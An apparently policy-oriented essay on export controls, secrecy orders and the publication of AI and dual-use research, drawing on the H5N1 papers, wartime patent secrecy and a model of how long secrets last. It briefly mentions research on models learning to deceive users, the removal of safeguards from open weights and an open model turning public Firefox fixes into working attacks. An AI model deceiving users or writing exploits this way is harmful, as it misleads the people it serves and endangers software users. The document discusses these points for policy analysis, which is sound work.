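When research loses the exclusion, the Commerce Department can require the researchers to get a licence, but the requirement is not automatic. Either the technology must be on the department's control list, or the department must send a letter like the one Anthropic received.

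The exclusion under the arms export rules is narrower. According to USF's *Resources for SRAs*, it covers fundamental research only at accredited American institutions of higher learning. A company that developed a model specifically for a weapon could not rely on it.

### Three publication cases

Suppose a professor with a federal grant finds a way to halve the cost of training a model. She can discuss it with her Chinese and Indian students and send drafts abroad without a licence. BIS's *What technologies are considered "fundamental research"?* confirms that the work qualifies even if every journal rejects it. BIS guidance also lets her work with an institution on the agency's Entity List of foreign organisations subject to special licensing, if the collaboration stays within fundamental research.

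If her funding agency wants the method kept secret, it is supposed to classify the work under NSDD-189. The directive is less helpful if an official calls and asks her to wait, because she is free to agree. If she promises to withhold the paper, she has accepted a restriction, and the exclusion will not cover her results until the promise ends. She would be safer letting the official read the manuscript while keeping her right to publish, as authors did under the 1981 review scheme.

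In the second case, a university and an AI company study how a model learns to deceive its users. The company provides computing power and the unpublished weights of one of its models. If the contract gives the company only a 30-day review to protect patents and its own confidential information, the results stay within the exclusion. If the company can veto embarrassing findings, the results lose the exclusion, and foreign students on the project could need licences to see their own team's results. Even with only the 30-day review, the exclusion covers the team's findings but not the weights the company supplied, so the university should find out before the project starts whether those weights are subject to controls.

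The third case is a company that wants to publish its weights for anyone to download. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling the weights of the most advanced models but exempting publicly available ones, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Four months later, the department said it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not finished repealing it.

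Officials have been friendlier to open models than to closed ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in August 2025 that the administration opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). A year later, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the voluntary testing framework would exempt open models. Part of the reason is practical. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* points out that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication.

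The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order suggested that Anthropic might invoke the exclusion for published software. That argument seems weak for Fable, which customers could use but not copy, and much stronger for weights posted on a public website. But the exclusion may not help a company that receives an export letter the day before it releases a model's weights, because they are not yet public. The company would then have to argue that the letter was a prior restraint.

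The Commerce Department could also change the exclusion. It still controls some published encryption software and online files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. An official might argue for a rule against open weights by comparing them to the gun files, since both let a computer do something dangerous without the user understanding how. The comparison is poor for most models, which have many harmless uses.

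### How much companies already publish

Frontier research was becoming less open before the government restricted any of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed many of the questions and added new companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

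IBM scored 95, while Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four others averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. Most published some safety tests, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorized answers.

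Developers can publish a model's weights while disclosing little about how they trained it. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 model releases against 24 disclosure requirements for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Releases with open weights but few other materials met about five requirements on average. Releases that also came with substantial training code and data, or enough information to reproduce them, met about 16. Between successive releases in the same family, the number of requirements met fell in 11 cases and rose in six. For DeepSeek, it fell from six to three.

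AI start-ups publish few scientific papers. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese science news site, describes a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues, who looked for papers led by staff at 317 AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion while private. More than half had none. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight had led five or more papers. The study left out blog posts and companies' own technical reports, where much AI research now appears, so its results are better evidence of the decline of journals than of total secrecy.

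### Telling commercial secrecy from government secrecy

Most of this secrecy is commercial, since patents give AI companies little protection for the methods they publish. An American secrecy order also can't have caused DeepSeek's falling score.

Commercial secrecy could hide the effects of a government request. If the NSA asked a company to leave a training method out of its next technical report, readers would probably assume that the company was protecting itself from competitors. The transparency index would record a missing answer without the reason. A company could also cite national security to avoid publishing embarrassing test results.

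Companies could label what they leave out of publications as commercial, hazardous or withheld at a government's request. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that OpenAI already lets outside evaluators say when it has made large cuts to their reports. Adding the reason would reveal little to an attacker. If officials forbade these labels, a company could instead publish a yearly count of omissions in each category.

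### What outside safety researchers need to see

Alignment researchers, who study how to make models pursue the goals people intend, can learn a good deal by questioning a public model. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that some research on a model's inner workings requires the weights themselves. This point is not controversial, although one of the framework's two sponsors, Z.AI, develops open models and has an interest in stressing their benefits.

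Researchers also need to know how a company trained and tested its model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends telling evaluators which topics the company excluded from the training data. This would help them distinguish a model that has little information about pathogens because its developer excluded the topic from one that has a great deal but usually refuses to provide it. Full transcripts of a company's own tests would also help outsiders find faulty methods or misleading results.

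The largest gap concerns models that companies use internally but have not released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies these as especially hard for outsiders to study. They may also be the most dangerous. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their strongest models could ever be released safely.

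AI companies already resist some outside scrutiny of their models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that two companies, including Anthropic, had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Both had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence. A person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that those secrets can overlap with the facts needed to judge a model's risk. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from new ones.

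Classification would replace these negotiations with a prohibition. Only evaluators with a clearance could read the test results, and they could not publish them or ask a foreign colleague to check them. If a new training method made models better at concealing their plans, safety researchers elsewhere would not know to look for the problem. They could still study open models, but those might not share the flaw. Some of the work would continue inside the government, with a few cleared specialists in place of a much larger group of critics.

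### When details help attackers more

Some results are dangerous to publish even when the research is useful. A transcript showing that a model gave good advice on growing a pathogen contains that advice. Publishing an explanation of how to bypass a model's safeguards helps its developer fix them but also lets others try the method.

Whether publication helps depends largely on how fast defenders can act on it. The developer of a closed model can block a new way around its safeguards for every user within days. Tse and colleagues point out that with open weights, a correction works only if the people running copies choose to install it, and anyone can remove the safeguards and share the result. Defences against a new pathogen can take years to develop, so the case for withholding research is strongest there.

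This argument justifies withholding particular details but not classifying the fact that a model failed a test, which the public needs to know and an attacker can rarely use.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists tried withholding details in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed between people. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to the journal Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

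In December 2011 the US government, on the advice of its biosecurity board, asked the authors and journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The request was voluntary, but NSDD-189 called for officials either to classify the research or to leave it alone. Classification would have achieved little, because Fouchier's team worked abroad and he had already described his results at a conference in Malta.

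The journals were willing to consider redaction if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, which proved to be the hardest part. Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks wanted to know which mutations to look for, and the two teams had used viruses from Indonesia and Vietnam. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and stop hundreds of recipients from passing the details on. Export law added to the difficulty because the parts left out of the papers would no longer count as published.

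In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mainly by flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The biosecurity board reviewed revised versions in March. Fouchier had made clearer that the ferrets did not die after catching his virus through the air, and the board also heard more about the benefits for monitoring outbreaks. It backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government still made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to Science. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

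No known outbreak or attack has been traced to the published flu studies. This is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because few people could have repeated the work and fewer would have wanted to. The dispute had more effect on later research. Flu scientists voluntarily stopped this kind of experiment for about a year. The US government began reviewing risky projects before and during the work, and from 2014 to 2017 it paused funding for some of them. Reviewing a project early is easier than redacting a finished paper that reviewers and colleagues have already read. For AI, early review would mean agreeing how to handle a dangerous result before a company starts looking for one.

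### Options between publication and secrecy

| Option | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | A flaw that defenders can repair by a known date | Someone else may find it first |
| Redaction | A paper whose conclusions matter more than its recipe | Experts may work out the missing part |
| Access for vetted researchers | Checking safety tests and unreleased models | Somebody must choose the researchers, and they may leak |
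| Proof without the method | Showing that an attack on a cipher is real | Others cannot learn from the method or improve it |

Delaying publication fits the export rules best. An author who intends to publish later can still share the work with reviewers and other researchers, and any protection the work loses under those rules returns when the restriction ends. Delay also gives defenders time. AI Frontiers calls the months before a model's release an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms could use the model to find and fix weaknesses.

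Redaction works well for safety reports, where a reader can often judge a test without seeing the dangerous answers. It works less well for a training method, because the details are usually the whole contribution. Giving vetted researchers access can partly make up for what is redacted. A company could let ten outside researchers read the full transcripts on its premises and publish their own conclusions. It should choose these researchers before any dispute begins, include foreigners, and settle any export licences in advance, to avoid the problem that defeated the H5N1 plan.

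Proving a result without revealing the method is easiest in cryptography. An independent expert could create 20 new keys and give the company only the public half of each. If the company returned the private halves, it would show that its attack works. If the attack were too slow to run, the company would need a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. Preparing one could take a lot of work. Either kind of proof, like the government's December warning, would also reveal to rivals that there is something to find.

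A training method is harder to prove in this way. Outsiders can test the finished model, but testing does not show how much the model cost to train or whether the method caused a particular flaw. A safety researcher trying to fix the flaw would still need to see the method.

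## Weighing what secrecy protects against what it costs

Economists have measured part of the harm from secrecy by tracking what happened to secret patents. The benefits are harder to measure, and the best evidence on them comes from the race to build the atomic bomb.

### Patents kept secret in the Second World War

Between 1940 and 1945, the US Patent Office imposed about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. On November 30, 1945, it lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this abrupt ending to study how secrecy had affected the inventions and their owners. He linked wartime lists of secret applications to nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979, leaving out those from the atomic bomb project.

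Gross compared inventions that stayed secret for years with those that stayed secret only briefly, measuring each against other patents from the same field and year. A simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would have been misleading because officials had picked out important inventions for secrecy. A secrecy order added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent filed in 1940, but almost nothing for one filed in 1945.

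Later inventors built less on work that had been secret for longer. Among owners without a contract from the government's wartime research office, a secret patent filed in 1945 was nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation from a later patent than one filed in 1940. Most of these citations were examiners' notes that a new invention was closely related to an older one. The difference appeared in patents filed three or four years later and then faded. Secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of improvements, but people returned to the original ideas.

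The orders also changed what firms worked on. Gross estimates that a firm whose wartime applications in a field were all secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a firm with almost no secret applications. The gap was 67 points for firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war. For all firms, it was still about 25 points in the late 1950s, long after most of the orders had ended.

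Firms with government research contracts showed no clear loss. They already had a customer for the secret work, and they could ask permission to share it with military suppliers. An AI company that sells to the Pentagon would probably suffer less from a secrecy order than a start-up hoping to sell to hospitals.

Secrecy also kept some products off the market. The catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical maker, listed about 10% of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents. In 1944 and 1946 they listed almost none of the terms from secret patents, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

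These results have limits. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped patenting. Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones. Citation records begin only in 1947. The total cost to the economy is unknown, and the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

Gross found that new technical words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in books and other patents in 1945, just as the orders were ending. This is good evidence that secrecy kept the inventions out of print, but we can learn little from it about whether spies obtained them, because spies don't publish what they learn.

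### Orders under the 1951 Act

Wartime is unusual, so evidence from later decades is a useful check. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) identifies 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders.

Nobody can cite a secret patent, so the study measured citations of the earlier public patents that secret ones built on. Suppose a secret radar patent from 1985 builds on a public one from 1980. If the secret patent would have inspired further work, keeping it secret should reduce later citations of the 1980 patent. The study compared 505 such earlier patents with 1,244 others from the same fields and years that had received the same number of citations before the secrecy order began.

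While the secrecy orders were in force, patents on the inventions they covered received about 40% fewer citations than would otherwise be expected. Estimates from other statistical methods range from 29% to 50% fewer. The shortfall did not shrink in the five years after publication.

Orders that lasted less than a year had no detectable effect, which supports the comparison because the Patent Office took about two years to publish a patent at the time anyway. Citations also fell among firms that did no defence research, which makes it less likely that the fall occurred only because defence contractors had stopped filing.

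The loss was statistically clear only for inventors more than 500 kilometres away. People nearby may have learned about the subject through colleagues, or may already have been working on the same problems. If AI follows this pattern, a secrecy order in San Francisco would harm a university in Ohio more than a nearby competitor.

The 40% figure is not a forecast for AI. The sample leaves out inventions that are still secret and earlier patents that nobody had cited, and many of the inventions concerned radar, explosives and materials. The figure also doesn't show what the missing inventors did instead, and some may have made equally useful inventions in another field.

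### What secrecy protected during the bomb project

The most famous success of secrecy is Enrico Fermi's decision to withhold his 1940 result on using graphite in reactors. In 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, concluded from his own measurements that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his samples contained impurities. Germany relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies sabotaged and bombed.

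Fermi's paper might have corrected the mistake, but its absence was probably not decisive. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, soon identified boron as a likely contaminant, and army officials apparently thought purer graphite would cost too much. In early 1942 the army also decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Secrecy may have kept Germany from building a working reactor, but there is little reason to think it prevented a German bomb.

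In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing on a subject could alert its rivals in the same way.

The Manhattan Project had military guards, censored mail and isolated towns. Its official history still records more than 1,500 cases after September 1943 in which project information reached unauthorised people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks were probably careless talk. The worst came from Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos who passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, and wartime security officers caught neither of them. A low count of known leaks is therefore weak evidence that a secret is safe.

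The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. They still took four years largely because they had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants. The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked well against Germany and Japan, but the American lead over the Soviet Union depended more on materials and industry.

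### What carries over to AI

Gross's evidence on small firms probably applies best to AI. In AI, as in radar, a large company can move its researchers to another project, but a start-up with one good idea can't.

The findings on timing apply less well to AI. In the 1980s a secrecy order of less than a year did no measurable harm because patents took so long to appear. AI researchers often publish within weeks of finishing their work, so a six-month order could hold up several rounds of improvement. The benefits of secrecy would also end sooner, because methods go out of date faster.

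More competitors are close to the frontier in AI today than in atomic research in 1940, when only a few governments could consider building an atomic bomb. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists models from Moonshot, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI near the top of one independent ranking. Adding Anthropic and Google makes at least seven developers, so a company with a secret has at least six rivals that might discover it independently.

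Chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A rival who steals a training method still needs chips to use it, though a method that lets training use less computing power is especially valuable to a rival with few chips. Once someone has worked out an attack on a cipher, carrying it out may take very little computing power, so a rival's shortage of chips would give defenders less protection.

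AI secrets are also much easier to copy. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but the bomb still took thousands of people years to build. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model as soon as they had suitable computers.

### How long a secret might last

A simple formula combines these differences. Suppose *n* rivals are looking for the same result, each finds it at an average rate of *h* times a year, and the secret leaks at an average rate of *k* times a year. If these events are independent and the rates stay constant, the secret will last an average of 1/(*nh* + *k*) years.

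All the inputs in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the formula behaves.

| Secret | Rivals (*n*) | Rediscovery rate per rival (*h*) | Leak rate (*k*) | Expected life | Expected life if nothing leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a specialised weapon | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| AI training method | 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 6 months | 8 months |
| Attack on a widely used cipher | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7.5 months | 8 months |

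For the training method, a rediscovery rate of 0.25 means that each rival would take four years on average to find it. With six rivals looking, the first would succeed after about eight months even if nothing leaked. Perfect security would add only two months to the secret's life, whereas it would double the life of the weapon secret. A government therefore gains less from guarding a result more closely when its rivals are better able to find it themselves.

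The expected life is an average, and most secrets would fail sooner. The training method has a 37% chance of staying secret for six months and a 14% chance of staying secret for a year.

The assumption that rivals rediscover a secret at constant, independent rates is doubtful for AI. Rivals read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so one discovery makes others more likely. Their models also improve, which should raise these rates over time. Both effects would shorten the time a secret lasts.

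Some rediscoveries do no harm, because the second discoverer also keeps the result secret. For estimating the risk of misuse, *n* should therefore include only rivals who would exploit or publish the result. If two of the six rivals would do either, the training method's expected life doubles to a year.

Anthropic and OpenAI's separate discoveries of cryptographic weaknesses in 2026 suggest the rediscovery rate for such work may be high. If they found the same weakness four months apart, the rate for one rival would be about three a year, six times the rate in the table. Three rivals working at that pace would find the attack in about six weeks. But one coincidence is a poor basis for an estimate, especially since the public heard about it because both companies succeeded, and discoveries that nobody has matched may remain unknown.

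### The gap between closed and open models

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is a broader measure of how quickly a lead disappears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

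Estimates of how far open models lag vary with the tests used and the period covered. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry, reported a longer gap in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute tested slightly older open models and put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

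These figures are close to the expected lives of the two AI secrets in the table, but that does not confirm the formula, because nobody has measured its inputs. The gap is also only a rough proxy for how long a secret lasts.

A benchmark score reflects hundreds of methods and a great deal of computing power, so a rival can reach the same score without discovering a particular secret. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lead is longer than the public one.

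Developers can also close the gap without a leak or a rediscovery, by training on a closed model's answers. Critics often say that Chinese companies catch up this way. Moonshot attributes the progress of its earlier model, Kimi K3, to original design changes. 佘 (2026) argues in the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3.1 Pro supports the company's case because it improved after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against copying. The argument is reasonable, but Moonshot could have collected answers before then.

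The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but by only four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or by accident.

In cybersecurity, a published model may also be weaker than its developer could have made it. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights. A government that judged Chinese abilities by that release would underestimate them.

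Some of these errors understate how long a secret lasts and others overstate it, so there is no simple correction. The gap is still useful for judging official claims. An official who expects secrecy to protect a general AI method for five years should have to explain why rivals who usually catch up within a year would take so much longer.

### A rule for deciding

An official has to weigh the harm that secrecy prevents while the secret holds against three drawbacks: repairs delayed because people don't know what to fix, follow-on work that nobody does, and mistakes that outside experts would have caught. The two economic studies are relevant to follow-on work, but neither measured delayed repairs or lost scrutiny, so officials would have to estimate those case by case.

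These costs continue for as long as the secrecy lasts, even if a rival has already found the result without anyone noticing. The benefit ends when the rival finds it. Secrecy is therefore worth continuing only while

chance that the secret still holds × monthly harm avoided > monthly cost of secrecy.

For example, if secrecy prevents $10 million of harm a month while the secret holds, and costs $4 million a month, secrecy should end once the chance that the secret still holds falls to 40%. If the secret has an expected life of *L* months, that happens after *L* × ln(10/4) months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

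The next table applies the rule to the same three secrets. It uses assumed costs and assumes that secrecy avoids $10 million of harm a month in each case.

| Secret | Delayed repairs, per month | Lost follow-on work, per month | Lost scrutiny, per month | Keep it secret for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a specialised weapon | None | $1 million | None | 11.5 years |
| Attack on a widely used cipher | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | 7 months |
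| AI training method | None | $6 million | $3 million | 19 days |

A weapon part can stay secret for years because it has few peaceful uses and few people are looking for it. Secrecy may even be a benefit if it prevents follow-on inventions that would have been better weapons. Keeping a training method secret does much more harm, because the method has many peaceful uses and safety researchers could look for faults in it if it were public.

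The result for the training method depends heavily on the harm avoided, which is the hardest input to estimate. If keeping the method from a foreign military were worth $40 million a month, secrecy would be justified for about nine months. An official who wants nine months of secrecy should be able to explain what the foreign military would do with the method and why it couldn't do the same with methods it already has.

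The answer for the cipher attack changes as follows when one assumption changes at a time.

| Change | Keep the attack secret for |
|---|---|
| No change | 7 months |
| Leaks stop completely | 7.3 months |
| The number of rivals doubles to six | 3.5 months |
| The harm avoided doubles to $20 million a month | 12 months |
| The harm avoided rises tenfold to $100 million a month | 24 months |
| Officials tell operators in confidence what to replace, so secrecy no longer delays repairs | 12 months |
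| Three-quarters of users finish their repairs, which cuts the harm avoided to $2.5 million a month | Publish now |

Greater danger justifies longer secrecy, but the period grows more slowly than the harm. Making the attack ten times as harmful extends the justified period from seven months to two years, by which time there is only a 4% chance that the attack is still secret. Confidentially telling operators what to replace does as much to justify a longer delay as doubling the harm, and it also makes people safer. The warning would raise the chance of a leak, but in this example the leak rate could reach about 13 times the assumed figure before it cancelled the gain.

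Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which an open model, GLM 5.3, studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The leak rate for a software flaw therefore jumps when the developer publishes the fix, and the developer should have the update ready to install before then. A warning to stop using a cipher reveals less, because it doesn't contain the attack.
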